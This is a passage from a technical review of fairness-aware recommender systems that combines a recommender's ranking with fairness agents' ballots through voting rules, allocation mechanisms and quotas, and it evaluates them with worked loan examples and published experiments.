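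Two-level ballots are different because they never put three loans in three different places. If the fairness agents have equal weight, ranking the loans by how many agents protect them, with the recommender breaking ties, meets all of Arrow's conditions for these ballots. Independence holds because the ballots on x and y alone determine which has the higher count. Weak Pareto holds because a loan that every agent prefers to another has a higher count. No agent is a dictator either. If one loan is only large and another is only from an under-funded country, the recommender decides between them. In the three-loan example, this rule gives the ranking c, b, a.

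The drawback is that one protected feature outweighs any difference in predicted interest. A loan that the lender would never fund ranks above a favourite if one more agent protects it than protects the favourite. Equal weights also matter because, with only two agents, the one with more weight would win every disagreement and become a dictator.

This workaround fails when the ballots are cascaded. A rule that uses only one pair can no longer recover the counts, because a cascaded ballot does not show which preferences come from the recommender.

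With two agents, one can check every remaining neutral rule that gives an order without ties. Suppose the recommender ranks x above y. If neither agent reverses the pair, weak Pareto puts x first. Otherwise the Country agent alone, the Size agent alone, or both reverse it. A rule must accept or reject the reversal in each of these three cases, so there are eight possible rules. Three of them always return the same voter's ballot. The other five each produce a cycle on some list. For example, a rule that requires both agents to agree on a reversal cycles on the loans a, b and c. A rule that accepts a reversal from either agent cycles if the recommender's top three are, in order, a large loan, a loan from an under-funded country, and another large loan, each with only one protected feature.

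Arrow's theorem therefore describes simple yes-or-no concerns poorly, but its consequences apply again once a designer breaks their ties with the recommender's ranking. In the continuing dispute about science, Okasha answered Morreau and another critic in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, and Boyer Kassem (2026) returned to the problem of conflicting criteria in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*.

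### What comparable scores cost

Rescoring satisfies independence, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship on any set of scores, as long as the weights don't let any one voter always prevail. It can do this because it uses information that Arrow's framework excludes. Okasha traces the idea to the economist Amartya Sen, who replaced each voter's ranking with a utility function, which gives each alternative a number for how much the voter gains from it.

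Arrow's result holds again in Sen's framework if we add the condition that the final order must stay the same when a voter's numbers change without changing that voter's ranking. Rescoring violates this condition. The earlier alternative scores of 0.9, 0.89 and 0.1 leave the recommender's ranking unchanged, but the totals would be 0.360 for a, 0.531 for b and 0.340 for c, which would change the final order from c, b, a to b, a, c. This seems right, since b is now nearly as attractive as a and also comes from an under-funded country.

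Using numerical scores does not by itself avoid the theorem, since Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each voter's scale can be stretched or shifted separately. A rule that adds scores also needs a common unit, so that one point from the recommender is worth as much as one point from an agent. If the recommender instead scored the same three loans 4.6, 3.8 and 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the bonus stayed at 0.5, rescoring would rank them a, b, c.

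The weights and the bonus set an exchange rate, whether or not anyone intended it. Here, coming from an under-funded country adds 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 to a loan's total. To have the same effect, its predicted score would have to rise by 0.175 / 0.40, or about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Being large is worth about 0.31. Changing the bonus for both features gives four different orders:

| Bonus | Final order |
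|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | a, b, c |
| 0.23 to 0.33 | b, a, c |
| 0.33 to 0.48 | b, c, a |
| Above 0.48 | c, b, a |

The bonus of 0.5 is only just high enough to put c first. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues chose that value because it had balanced fairness and accuracy well in earlier work. This is a sensible way to tune software, but it doesn't show that a protected feature is worth half a point of predicted interest. No measurement converts between a prediction of what a lender will do and a bonus that expresses what the site owes to borrowers.

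A designer who escapes Arrow's theorem in this way faces the problem that Kuhn described, because many bonuses give a well-behaved rule and the ballots provide no reason to prefer one of them. The choice is explicit, though, so stakeholders can discuss whether an under-funded country should be worth 0.44 points, whereas few people could say whether Ranked Pairs treats borrowers better than Borda. If stakeholders accept such a trade-off, rescoring is the most defensible of the five rules. If they reject all such trade-offs, Ranked Pairs is a reasonable choice because it needs no common scale and runs quickly.

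### Discussion in place of a vote

Agents built on language models can argue about a list as well as vote on it. In mediation, a model reads the stakeholders' positions and writes a compromise. Uchoa, Oliveira and colleagues compared mediation with numerical aggregation in *Natural-language Mediation versus Numerical Aggregation in Multi-stakeholder AI Governance* (2026). They used invented types of stakeholder in education and generated their preferences, on a five-point scale, from descriptions of personas. According to Forster and colleagues, mediation could favour marginalised groups, while aggregation tended to maximise overall utility.

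This is weak evidence against voting as such. Forster and colleagues object that the comparison included only one aggregation method, even though different voting rules produce very different results. In the three-loan example, switching from Kemeny to rescoring moves the loan that both agents protect from last place to first. Any advantage of mediation for marginalised groups could therefore come from the particular rule it was compared with. It could also come from the mediating model's tendency to favour those groups, which might not match the weights the stakeholders had agreed.

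Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, studied debate without a mediator. Over three rounds, two language-model agents proposed and criticised ways to divide scarce hospital resources, including three intensive-care places and two ventilators, among eight patients. Agent A received documents on one of six ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or John Rawls's view that the worst-off should come first. Its opponent was either agent B, which had no ethical instructions, or agent C, which was told to put some demographic groups ahead of clinical need. The 600 debates covered every combination of 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two opponents. The models were Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024.

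For the Rawlsian framework, the measure was the share of needs met for the worst-off patient:

| Debate | Agent A's final proposal | Opponent's final proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A, with Rawlsian documents, against B | 0.668 | 0.371 |
| A, with Rawlsian documents, against C | 0.593 | 0.061 |

Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness emerges from the exchange, and that the agents can together reach allocations that neither would have reached alone. The figures in the table give this limited support. Agent A's proposal was worse for the worst-off patient when its opponent was biased, and agent C still left that patient with almost nothing. Each agent also submitted its own final proposal, and a hospital with two proposals that far apart would still need a rule to choose between them or combine them. The main experiment has no vote on the same patients for comparison. The measure is also generous,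 since it counts any amount of a resource above zero as meeting the need, so one hour of nursing scores the same as forty.

The more important finding for fairness agents is that agent A did not reliably serve the framework it was given. Against agent B, it scored 0.668 on the Rawlsian measure with Rawlsian documents but 0.743 with prioritarian ones, which call for extra weight on gains to disadvantaged people. On the utilitarian measure, expected survival, it scored 5.170 with utilitarian documents and 5.541 with prioritarian ones. Chaki and colleagues suspect a built-in leaning towards the prioritarian view. A designer therefore can't assume that a language model prompted to represent a concern will do so as reliably as a line of code that checks whether a loan is above $5,000.

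Chaki and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to agree to Arrow's theorem, but the theorem applies only loosely here. It concerns rules that combine several rankings into one, whereas these agents exchanged quantities and arguments. The paper's statement of the theorem also leaves out the condition of unrestricted domain. A simpler explanation for agent C's proposals is that it had instructions to be unfair.

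Discussion can also lose information that a vote would keep. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Deliberative Illusion* that when language-model agents deliberate, facts drop out of the discussion and the agents' positions become more alike. Agreement may then mean that a minority concern has disappeared. A Size agent with a weight of 0.25 could stop raising its concern in a debate, but its ballot in a vote always counts for 0.25.

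A single model that judges the whole conflict has a related weakness. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, found that such judges mix up estimating how much each stakeholder would benefit with deciding how to combine the benefits, which produces hidden, unstable weights. Instead, a model could estimate the benefits and a fixed formula could combine them. People could inspect the formula, but adding the estimates would again require a common scale.

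Forster and colleagues plan to explore a different approach, in which a voting rule produces the list and a language model explains which concerns the rule favoured and what was lost by favouring them. This would help with Ranked Pairs and Kemeny, whose results are hard to explain to a borrower. The model should base its explanation on the recorded ballots, weights and majorities, so that a reader can check that the majority the rule set aside was the 60% majority for c over a.

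## Setting each agent's weight, turn to vote or guaranteed share

A designer can control how much each fairness concern counts by adjusting the voting weights, letting the agents take turns, or guaranteeing protected groups a share of the final list. The weights also determine whether the majorities form a cycle, so adjusting them is less simple than it looks.

### Weights that create a cycle

In the three-loan example, the recommender ranks a, b, c, the Country agent protects b and c, and the Size agent protects only c. Give the recommender a weight of *r* out of a total of 1 and split the rest equally, so that each fairness agent has *w* = (1 − *r*)/2. With two-level ballots:

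- Loan a beats b if *r* > *w*, because the Size agent ties them. This requires *r* to be above 1/3.
- Loan b beats c under the same condition, because the Country agent ties them.
- Loan c beats a if 2*w* > *r*, because both agents prefer c. This requires *r* to be below 1/2.

When *r* is between 1/3 and 1/2, all three results hold and the majorities cycle. With cascaded ballots, the Size agent also votes for a over b, and the Country agent for b over c. The recommender's side then wins both pairs by *r* + *w* to *w*, so the majorities cycle for every positive *r* below 1/2.

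| Recommender's weight | Two-level ballots | Cascaded ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | c, b, a | cycle |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | cycle | cycle |
| Above 1/2 | a, b, c | a, b, c |

With cascaded ballots, the fairness agents cannot change the majority order at any weight without causing a cycle. With two-level ballots, they can do so only when the recommender's weight is below 1/3, where either agent alone can outvote it. The lender's interests then only break ties between loans with the same number of protected features.

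A general condition covers two-level ballots with any number of agents and any weights. Let *P*(x) be the protection weight of x, meaning the total weight of the agents that protect it. If the recommender ranks x above y and y above z, the three items form a cycle exactly when:

- *P*(z) − *P*(x) is more than *r*, so z beats x;
- *P*(y) − *P*(x) is less than *r*, so x beats y; and
- *P*(z) − *P*(y) is less than *r*, so y beats z.

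A cycle in the other direction is impossible, because two steps of more than *r* each would have to add up to less than *r*.

For loans a, b and c, the condition means that the recommender's weight is greater than each agent's weight but less than their sum. The earlier weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 meet it, so those voters would also produce a cycle with two-level ballots.

Adding agents makes cycles harder to avoid. With *n* equally weighted agents, some lists produce a cycle at almost any recommender weight between 1/(*n* + 1) and 1/2. Kiva may need 5 to 10 agents, which would put the lower end of that range between 1/6 and 1/11.

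### When the recommender decides alone

If the recommender's weight is above one half, Copeland, Ranked Pairs and Kemeny return its list whenever that list has no ties. Aird and colleagues warned in 2023 that too high a recommender weight can leave the agents with no influence, especially under such winner-take-all rules, while too low a weight can make the lists unacceptably inaccurate. They used a fixed weight and suggested that a later system could learn it from experience.

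The Borda ranking still changes, as in the earlier example of a loan that rose from 50th place to about 30th. In general, if one agent has all the remaining weight and protects a single loan that the recommender ranks in place *p*, its cascaded ballot moves that loan above every loan ranked below place *r* × *p*. At *r* = 0.6, a loan in 16th place moves up to 10th, and one in 17th place moves up to 11th. If the site shows ten loans, the agent can therefore bring in a loan only from places 11 to 16.

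Rescoring also depends on the weights, but the size of the bonus matters as much. With weights of 0.6 for the recommender and 0.2 for each agent, a bonus of 0.5 leaves the three loans in the order a, b, c. Doubling the bonus to 1 reverses the order, with totals of 0.64 for c, 0.62 for b and 0.54 for a. The effect of a 0.6 recommender weight therefore depends on which rule and bonus the designer chooses.

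### Three ways to allocate agents

In *And the Winner Is…*, Sonboli, Burke and colleagues (2020) noted that an earlier method, which gave each protected feature its own weight, required someone to set the weights carefully, and that the weights sometimes interacted in unexpected ways. Their system, the original SCRUF, instead picked one concern for each user. They argued that if promoting a concern never makes its own fairness score worse, the scores can indicate how often each concern should get a turn.

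The experiments on SCRUF-D compared three allocation mechanisms. Let *m* be an agent's evaluation of recent lists and *c* its compatibility with the current user.

- *Least Fair* picks the agent with the lowest *m* and ignores *c*.
- *Lottery* gives each agent a score of (1 − *m*) × *c*², divides it by the sum of all the agents' scores, and uses the result as the agent's chance of being the one drawn.
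- *Weighted* calculates the same numbers but uses them as voting weights, so every agent below its target takes part.

For example, suppose recent lists have been worse for the Country agent, but the lender who has just arrived is a better match for the Size agent:

| | Country agent | Size agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness so far, *m* | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Compatibility, *c* | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| (1 − *m*) × *c*² | 0.150 | 0.192 |
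| Least Fair | takes part | does not take part |
| Lottery | 44% chance | 56% chance |
| Weighted | 44% of the agents' weight | 56% of the agents' weight |

Squaring compatibility makes it matter more compared with fairness, although Aird and colleagues wrote in 2024 that squaring discounts it somewhat. Squaring makes the numbers smaller, but only their ratios matter after the division, and squaring widens those. Without the square, the Country agent would have the 56% chance. A designer who wants compatibility to matter less needs an exponent below 1.

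The definition of compatibility can matter even more. The 2023 experiments on Kiva data measured it by entropy, which favours lenders with varied habits. The 2024 experiments instead measured how often a feature appeared among the items a user had liked, relative to the average. A lender who has funded only large loans has the lowest possible compatibility with the Size agent under the first measure, but among the highest under the second.

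Whoever sets the agents' fairness targets also partly sets their weights. In the 2023 experiments, an agent's fairness score was the share of its protected loans in the last 100 lists divided by a target, which was 30% for large loans and 20% for loans from under-funded countries. If large loans make up 15% of recommendations, a 30% target gives the Size agent a score of 0.5, while a 20% target gives it 0.75. The higher target doubles the (1 − *m*) part of its lottery score. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that allocation assumes the agents' scores are comparable, which they consider a weaker assumption than comparing fairness with revenue.

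### The six-loan example as a sequence of turns

The six-loan example from the Background shows how turns spread a conflict over time. The first user has lent only to small loans in Central America and the Middle East, but across many sectors and to both men and women. The Health, Africa and large-loan agents start with a fairness score of 0.5. The Gender Parity agent starts at 1, so it has no chance of being drawn.

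Suppose that compatibility is 0.8 for Health and Gender Parity and 0.4 for the other two. The lottery formula then gives the Health agent a 67% chance and the Africa and large-loan agents about 17% each. In the published example, the lottery draws Health. The resulting list includes loan 4, which is large, so the large-loan agent reaches its target without a turn.

By the time the second user arrives, Health is also satisfied, and Gender Parity has fallen to 0.9 because the first list had only women's loans. With Africa at 0.25 and the same compatibilities, Africa has a 65% chance and Gender Parity 35%, and Africa wins.

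Loan 1 won the random tie-break for third place. It has the only male borrower, so it also satisfied the Gender Parity agent. If loan 2 had won, both lists would have contained only women's loans, and the Gender Parity agent would still have been due a turn.

If the Health and Africa agents had instead shared the fairness weight of 0.25 equally for the first user, the list would have been 6, 4, 5. Their weights of 0.125 each would have broken a tie for third place in the recommender's own ranking in favour of the health loan, but they would have been too small to change anything else.

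### Can one agent and the recommender produce a cycle?

Two voters who each rank every item cannot produce a cycle, even if their ballots contain ties. If one voter has more weight, that voter decides every pair it does not tie and the other decides the rest, which produces a ranking. With equal weights, an item beats another only if one voter prefers it and the other does not rank it lower, and a chain of such wins cannot return to its starting point.

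Taking turns can still produce a cycle when one voter has not seen an item and the rule ignores that voter's ballot for pairs that include the item. Suppose the recommender ranks a above b but has never scored c, while a Size agent with less weight submits the graded ballot b, c, a. The recommender's greater weight puts a above b. The agent alone decides the other two pairs and puts b above c and c above a, so the result is a cycle. To rule out such cycles, the designer must also fill the gaps in the ballots.

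When only the recommender and one drawn agent vote, a pairwise rule returns the heavier voter's ranking. If the recommender has a weight of 0.4 and the drawn agent has 0.6, a lender who gets the Size agent sees c, a, b, and the next lender, who gets the Country agent, sees b, c, a. If the recommender has 0.6, both lenders see a, b, c. Borda and rescoring can produce compromises between the two voters' rankings.

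The same total weight can have very different effects under Lottery and Weighted. If Lottery gives one agent a weight of 0.6, that agent can outvote a recommender with 0.4. If Weighted gives two agents 0.3 each, the recommender wins any pair on which only one of them disagrees with it. Aird and colleagues (2023) attributed the weak effect of Weighted allocation under pairwise rules to the recommender outvoting agents that rarely supported one another. Weighted allocation can also bring cycles back, and because the weights vary by lender, the same agents may produce a cycle for one lender and a clear order for the next.

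### Agents that rarely get a turn

Least Fair can starve an agent, giving it few or no turns because another agent's score is always lower. This happens when the other agent's concern is hard to satisfy. Suppose a site shows ten loans from a list of 50, and 4% of the candidates are large. Even if it showed every large candidate, large loans would average 20% of the recommendations. With a target of 30%, the Size agent's score could not rise above 0.67. If the Country agent's score stayed at 0.70 without help, Least Fair would choose the Size agent every time, although further turns could not bring the Size agent's score to its target. The Lottery would give the Country agent 47% of the turns if the two were equally compatible with users.

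In a 2023 simulation, Aird and colleagues saw partial starvation, in which one agent got few turns. Least Fair kept choosing the other agent, whose target was hard to reach, even while arriving users had little interest in the items that agent promoted.

The Lottery can give too few turns to a different kind of concern, one with low compatibility. Suppose one agent has a fairness score of 0 and a compatibility of 0.1, while another has nearly reached its target, with a fairness score of 0.9 and a compatibility of 0.8. Their lottery scores are 0.01 and 0.064, so the first agent gets only 14% of the turns, even though its protected items have had no exposure. Burke and colleagues suggest looking ahead as well as back. If few users are compatible with a concern, the system should probably allocate that concern's agent whenever a compatible user arrives, whatever the current fairness scores.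 A designer could also set a minimum chance for every agent below its target.

Compatibility also affects how the loss of accuracy is spread across users. Users with narrow, popular tastes match few agents, so they may get fully personalised lists while more open-minded users get less accurate ones. Burke and colleagues call the narrow users "bossy" and suggest that everyone might have to contribute to fairness at some minimum level. Least Fair already does this crudely, because it ignores compatibility.

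Taking turns does not suit some concerns. If a news site must not present a group of people in an unrepresentative way, a good list for one reader cannot make up for a bad list for another. Burke and colleagues note that an agent for such a concern would have to take part every time, and might override personalisation.

### Guaranteed shares and overlapping features

Even a very large weight in a vote does not guarantee a result. Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison (2022), in *MANI-Rank*, tested a version of Kemeny that gave more weight to fairer ballots. The fairest of the 150 ballots had a weight of 150 and the least fair had a weight of 1. The final ranking still missed the fairness target.

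The alternative is to impose limits on the list itself. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a method that sets a minimum and a maximum number of items from each group among the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, then finds the most useful ranking within those limits. The groups can be defined by several features at once, or by combinations of them.

When features overlap, one item can count towards several minimums. Suppose the six-loan site shows three loans and wants the highest total of predicted scores that its quotas allow:

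| Minimum of one loan from each of these groups | Best three loans | Total predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 6, 4, 5 | 1.4 |
| Health, Africa | 6, 4, 2 | 1.1 |
| Health, Africa, men | 6, 5, 1 | 0.9 |

Adding the Africa quota replaces health loan 5 with health loan 2, because loan 2 fills both quotas, even though the lender is less likely to want it. Adding the quota for men brings loan 5 back, because loan 1 now fills the African place. So the borrower of loan 5 gains or loses a place because of quotas unrelated to health. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (2019) studies the impact of such constraints by comparing the items selected from each group with the ones passed over.

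Quotas that are easy to meet separately can also be impossible to meet together. The six loans include two health loans, one loan to a man and two Middle Eastern loans. A list of three cannot contain two health loans, a loan to a man and a Middle Eastern loan, because no loan belongs to more than one of these groups. Voting does not have this problem, because a voting rule with a tie-break always returns a list.

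When groups can overlap arbitrarily, checking whether any list meets every minimum is NP-complete, although a computer can usually do it for short lists. The algorithm in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) guarantees its group limits for groups that do not overlap and for groups nested inside one another, such as countries within continents. The paper leaves arbitrary overlaps as an open question. Groups based on country and loan size usually overlap without being nested, because only some large loans come from under-funded countries.

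### Limits on every feature and every combination

Cachel and colleagues set limits on several features together. For each group, they take every pair of one member and one non-member and calculate the share of pairs in which the member ranks higher. A share of 0 means the whole group is at the bottom, 1 means it is at the top, and 0.5 is parity. The shares of any two groups of the same feature must not differ by more than a chosen limit. A separate limit applies to intersections, which are groups defined by all the features at once, such as Black women.

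Their Fair-Kemeny method finds the ranking within these limits that disagrees least with the ballots. For longer lists, faster versions start from a Borda, Copeland or Schulze ranking (Schulze is another pairwise rule). At each step, they find the feature or intersection with the largest gap and swap a member of its best-placed group with a lower-ranked member of its worst-placed group.

Both kinds of limit are necessary. In tests with a limit of 0.1, controlling gender and race separately left large gaps between intersections, while controlling only intersections left too large a gap between genders. The second result can occur, for example, with two genders and five races, with equal numbers in all ten intersections. If every group of women has a share of 0.45 and every group of men has 0.55, the gap between intersections is 0.10. Each group of women is compared with nine other groups,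 four of which are also women, and the comparisons among women average 0.5. For their overall share to be 0.45, women must win only 41% of their comparisons with men, so the gap between genders is 0.18.

In a case study, researchers ranked 200 students by maths, reading and writing scores and merged the three rankings. Under ordinary Kemeny, students with subsidised lunches had a share of 0.33 and the others 0.67. Fair-Kemeny with a limit of 0.05 changed the shares to 0.48 and 0.52, and reduced the largest gap between intersections from 0.52 to 0.05. Tighter limits produced rankings that disagreed more with the ballots.

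On short lists, however, these limits may be impossible to meet. In the three-loan example, parity for large loans requires c to be in the middle. Parity for under-funded countries requires a to be there, with b and c on either side, so no order can satisfy both.

Parity across a whole ranking is also a poor goal for a site that shows only the top ten. If a 50-loan list has one large loan, parity puts that loan near 25th place, where the lender never sees it. The method suits decisions where every place matters, such as dividing scholarship money. A microlending site would do better to set minimums for the places it shows.

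The number of intersections also grows quickly. Five yes-or-no features define 32 intersections and ten define 1,024, far more than a 50-loan list can represent. A designer would have to choose the few intersections that matter, which the method allows.

### Quotas when the ballots are short

A quota can also fail because the ballots contain too few eligible items. Cachel and Rundensteiner (2024) state an impossibility result in *PreFAIR* that no rule using only the ranked candidates can meet a quota if the voters have together ranked fewer members of the group than it requires. If 4% of loans are large and a recommender's 50-loan list is unrelated to size, 40% of lists will have fewer than two large loans, so no voting rule can meet a quota of two from those lists.

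Their method, PreFair, extends the ballots when necessary. It averages the features of the candidates that a voter ranked, leaving out protected features, then adds the unranked candidates in order of their similarity to this average. The voter can correct the additions. A recommender could use this to find large loans that resemble those already on the lender's list. The average could mislead if the lender likes two very different kinds of loan, because it would fall somewhere between them.

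PreFair then fills the places with a modified single transferable vote. In an ordinary single transferable vote, candidates with enough votes win places, the weakest drop out, and spare votes pass to the next choices on the ballots. PreFair makes three changes to protect the quotas:

- It does not eliminate a candidate if that would leave the group with too few members to fill its quota.
- If a group has only just enough candidates left, all of them win places.
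- Once a group has filled its quota, its remaining candidates drop out and their votes move on.

Finally, PreFair spreads the groups through the ranking so that one group does not take all the top places. In one test, voters ranked countries by happiness and no ballot included an African country. PreFair still produced a list with equal numbers from every region, which the other methods could not do. This balance usually left its lists with fewer of the voters' top choices.

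The method handles only one feature, and each candidate must belong to exactly one group. Cachel and Rundensteiner leave intersections to future work. A designer could treat every combination of features as a separate group, but a loan that is both large and from an under-funded country would no longer count towards both quotas. One place could then not serve several concerns, which is the main advantage of overlapping groups.

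### Tolerances and checks on each list

When quotas are impossible, a system can instead limit how much each criterion may worsen. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* does this for three criteria with a method called AURORA, which shrinks the data by merging users with similar ratings. AURORA accepts a merge only if the gap in average benefit between two groups rises by no more than 0.1, and the variety of the list and each group's share of relevant items fall by no more than 0.05. It always compares against the original data, so small losses over many merges cannot add up past these limits.

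This keeps an existing level of fairness but does not guarantee a good one, because the test compares the result with the starting point, which may itself be very unfair. A method can also do better on one criterion and worse on another. On ratings of professors, AURORA's top ten had the highest share of women of any method, at 60%, and much more variety than Borda's list. But its gap in average ratings between male and female professors was 0.112, compared with 0.065 for Borda. No method was best on every criterion across the five datasets. Gender was the only protected feature, so the results concern several measures of fairness for one feature rather than conflicts between features.

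*FAIRGate* (Jain, Ayiku and Fletcher, 2026) combines turns with checks. For each user, a language model chooses one or more policies from a fixed set, such as adding less popular films, balancing genres, or protecting the match with the user's past tastes. Ordinary code then edits the list and checks that it satisfies the chosen policies without losing too much relevance. If the check fails, the system can relax a lower-priority policy or leave the list unchanged and record the reason. The system therefore has a defined response when a quota can't be met, but somebody has to set the priorities.

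For 1,000 users of the film site MovieLens, the final list satisfied the selected policy in 61% of cases, compared with 9% when the system applied the policies in a fixed order. This comparison favors the language model, because the model helps choose the policy that its lists must satisfy. Jain and colleagues also used separate data to work out which policy would bring the largest gain for each user. The model's choice matched that policy only 29% of the time, compared with 45% for the fixed order. The fixed order also spread exposure more evenly among genres.

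The model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose less popular films as the main policy for only one user in 1,000, although these films' share of the lists still rose from 10.6% to 12.8%. It is a small model from 2024, and a current one might choose better. But a language model can leave a concern with few or no turns, just as Least Fair can, so a site that delegates the choice should record how often each concern gets a turn.

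## Measuring whether the combined list is fair and still useful

A designer has to measure how fair the finished lists are by each agent's own standard and how well they still match what users want. Recording how often each agent took part is not enough, because an agent can take part in every vote without changing what users see.

### Accuracy

The SCRUF-D experiments measure accuracy with *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG). Each item the user wants adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points to the list's total if it is in place *i*, so it adds 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.50 in third and 0.29 in tenth. nDCG divides this total by the highest total any list could have, which gives a score from 0 to 1.

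Suppose the lender in the three-loan example later funds only loan a. The recommender's list (a, b, c) scores 1 and the rescored list (c, b, a) scores 0.50. If the lender funds only b instead, both lists score 0.63.

Waiting to see what people fund is usually impractical, so researchers hide part of the past data and check whether the lists recover it. In their 2024 journal article, Aird and colleagues held back the most recent 20% of each user's history. This test treats a loan as unwanted if the lender never funded it, even if the lender never saw it. It can therefore undervalue lists that promote loans the site used to neglect.

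Simulated users have no history to hold out for testing, so the researchers treat the recommender's original list as correct. Any change the agents make can therefore only lower the nDCG score. In these experiments, nDCG measures how much the agents rearranged the list and doesn't show whether users would like the result.

### Each agent's own score

Fairness agents can use different measures, and the choice affects which list looks best. Three measures from the SCRUF-D experiments are the share of protected items on the list, a total that gives protected items more credit near the top, and the *reciprocal rank* of the first protected item, which is 1 divided by its place. The table applies them to three lists of ten loans, using nDCG's discounts for the second measure:

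| Places of the large loans | Share of the list | Rank-discounted total | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 20% | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 6, 8 and 10 | 30% | 0.96 | 0.17 |

Each list is best on exactly one measure. The share makes sense if lenders look through the whole list, and the discounted total makes sense if they start at the top and soon stop. Reciprocal rank suits a concern that one good example can satisfy, such as the Africa agent's concern in the six-loan case.

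In the 2023 experiments, every agent divided its share by its target, as described earlier, and capped the result at 1.

An average over a whole experiment can hide a long period of neglect. Suppose the target is 20%, and protected items never appear for the first 100 users but fill 40% of the places for the next 100. The overall share is exactly 20%. The 2024 journal article therefore also tracks *fairness regret*, which adds 1 − *m* after each user, where *m* is the agent's current fairness score. The regret in this example is more than 100, while a steady 20% would give 0. Forster and colleagues also include fairness regret in their framework for language-model agents.

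### One number for several agents

A plain average of the agents' scores can look good when one agent does well and another gets nothing. The SCRUF-D studies use a summary called the *l-1/2 norm*, which penalises inequality. For two agents with scores *m*₁ and *m*₂, it is

(√*m*₁ + √*m*₂)² / 4

With *n* agents, the sum has *n* square roots and the divisor is *n*². If all the scores are equal, the norm equals the average. Otherwise, it is lower:

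| Scores of two agents | Average | l-1/2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The penalty is mild unless one score is close to zero, so a designer should still look at the separate scores. An agent that overshoots its target can also raise the norm. Scores of 1.5 and 0.2 give a norm of 0.70, the same as two scores of 0.7, but capping the first score at 1 lowers the norm to 0.52. The journal article caps scores when it allocates agents but not in its final results, and this changes which rule looks better.

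Using different measures creates another problem. A score of 0.5 may be easy to reach on one measure and hard on another, but the norm counts the two scores equally.

### The 2023 experiments and the effect of ties

Three of the four SCRUF-D studies discussed here date from before 2025, so their findings are early results. In the first, Aird and colleagues (2023) combined two agents with the recommender under four rules (rescoring, Borda, Copeland and Ranked Pairs) and three allocation mechanisms, making twelve combinations. They ran these on two datasets:

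| | Synthetic data | Microlending data from Kiva |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 4,005 |
| Items | 5,000 | 2,673 "pseudo-items", each standing for a group of similar loans |
| Fairness targets | 25% for each agent | 30% for large loans, 20% for under-funded countries |
| Bonus for a protected item | 0.1 | 0.6 for large loans, 0.3 for under-funded countries |

In the synthetic data, only about 4% of items had the first protected feature and 5% had the second, so both targets were demanding.

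The rules fell into a rough order on each dataset, from the most accurate and least fair to the least accurate and most fair:

- *Synthetic:* Ranked Pairs, rescoring, Borda, Copeland.
- *Microlending:* rescoring, Borda, Ranked Pairs, Copeland.

Copeland was at the fair end both times, but Ranked Pairs moved from one end almost to the other. Aird and colleagues attribute this to how the two rules handled the many ties in the agents' ballots. Copeland counted a tie as half a win for each item, while Ranked Pairs broke ties at random.

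The three-loan example shows how much this can matter. With two-level ballots and equal weights, c beats a, while a ties with b and b ties with c. Copeland gives c 1.5 points, b 1 point and a 0.5 points, so the order is always c, b, a. Suppose Ranked Pairs accepts c over a, then takes the two ties in random order and tosses a coin for each:

| Final order | Chance under Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|
| c, b, a | 25% |
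| b, c, a | 37.5% |
| c, a, b | 37.5% |

Loan b is now as likely to come first as last. Loan c, which both agents protect, loses first place in three runs out of eight, but never under Copeland.

Aird and colleagues say that the recommender's ranking dominated in many of the random orders in the synthetic data. They suggest that tie-breaking mattered less on Microlending because those data are noisier. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by running the two rules with the same tie-breaking method. Cascaded ballots would remove most of the ties but would also give the recommender more influence.

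Weighted allocation did not follow the pattern under Copeland and Ranked Pairs, where the recommender outvoted the agents. Borda and rescoring were less affected because they add up contributions instead of letting one side decide the order of each pair.

Aird and colleagues expected the Least Fair allocation mechanism to be less accurate than the Lottery mechanism because Least Fair ignores what the user likes. But with a few exceptions, Lottery was less accurate, and also fairer. Least Fair left a wider gap between the two agents' scores, possibly because it rarely chose one of them.

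In a second synthetic experiment, users arrived in three groups, first those who suited one agent, then those who suited the other, then those who suited neither. Protected items were rarer than in the first synthetic dataset. Ranked Pairs was now among the fairer but less accurate rules, and Weighted was more often a good choice. How the rules compare therefore depends on the data, so a site can't rely on a ranking of rules from someone else's dataset.

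### Comparing rules at the same level of accuracy

The 2023 study used a fixed recommender weight, so each combination produced a single pair of accuracy and fairness results. That makes it hard to tell whether one rule is better or merely set to favour fairness more. With a different weight, rescoring might have matched Copeland's accuracy and fairness results.

Kompan, Havrila and colleagues (2026) found in *D3.1 Validated Trustworthy RS methods for Multi-objective and multi-stakeholder setting* that judging a method by a single trade-off point can be misleading. They re-examined SMORL4RS, which trains a recommender to balance accuracy, diversity and novelty, with a separate weight for each goal. Even after they corrected the code, which had rewarded every recommendation as accurate, changing a goal's weight had no systematic effect on the measure of that goal. The method's reported advantages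 largely disappeared when they compared the whole range of trade-offs. Simpler models were about as diverse when allowed to lose up to 5% of their best accuracy.

The same procedure works for fairness agents. A designer can run each rule with many recommender weights, discard the settings that lose too much accuracy, and compare the best remaining result for each rule. The designer can also use these runs to check that raising an agent's weight raises its score, as intended.

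### Three definitions of fairness at once

In the 2023 experiments, both agents used the same fairness measure. Aird (2024) then tested three agents, each using a different one of the measures above, on Microlending and MovieLens data. Rescoring did best. On Microlending, its l-1/2 norm was above 0.9 with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

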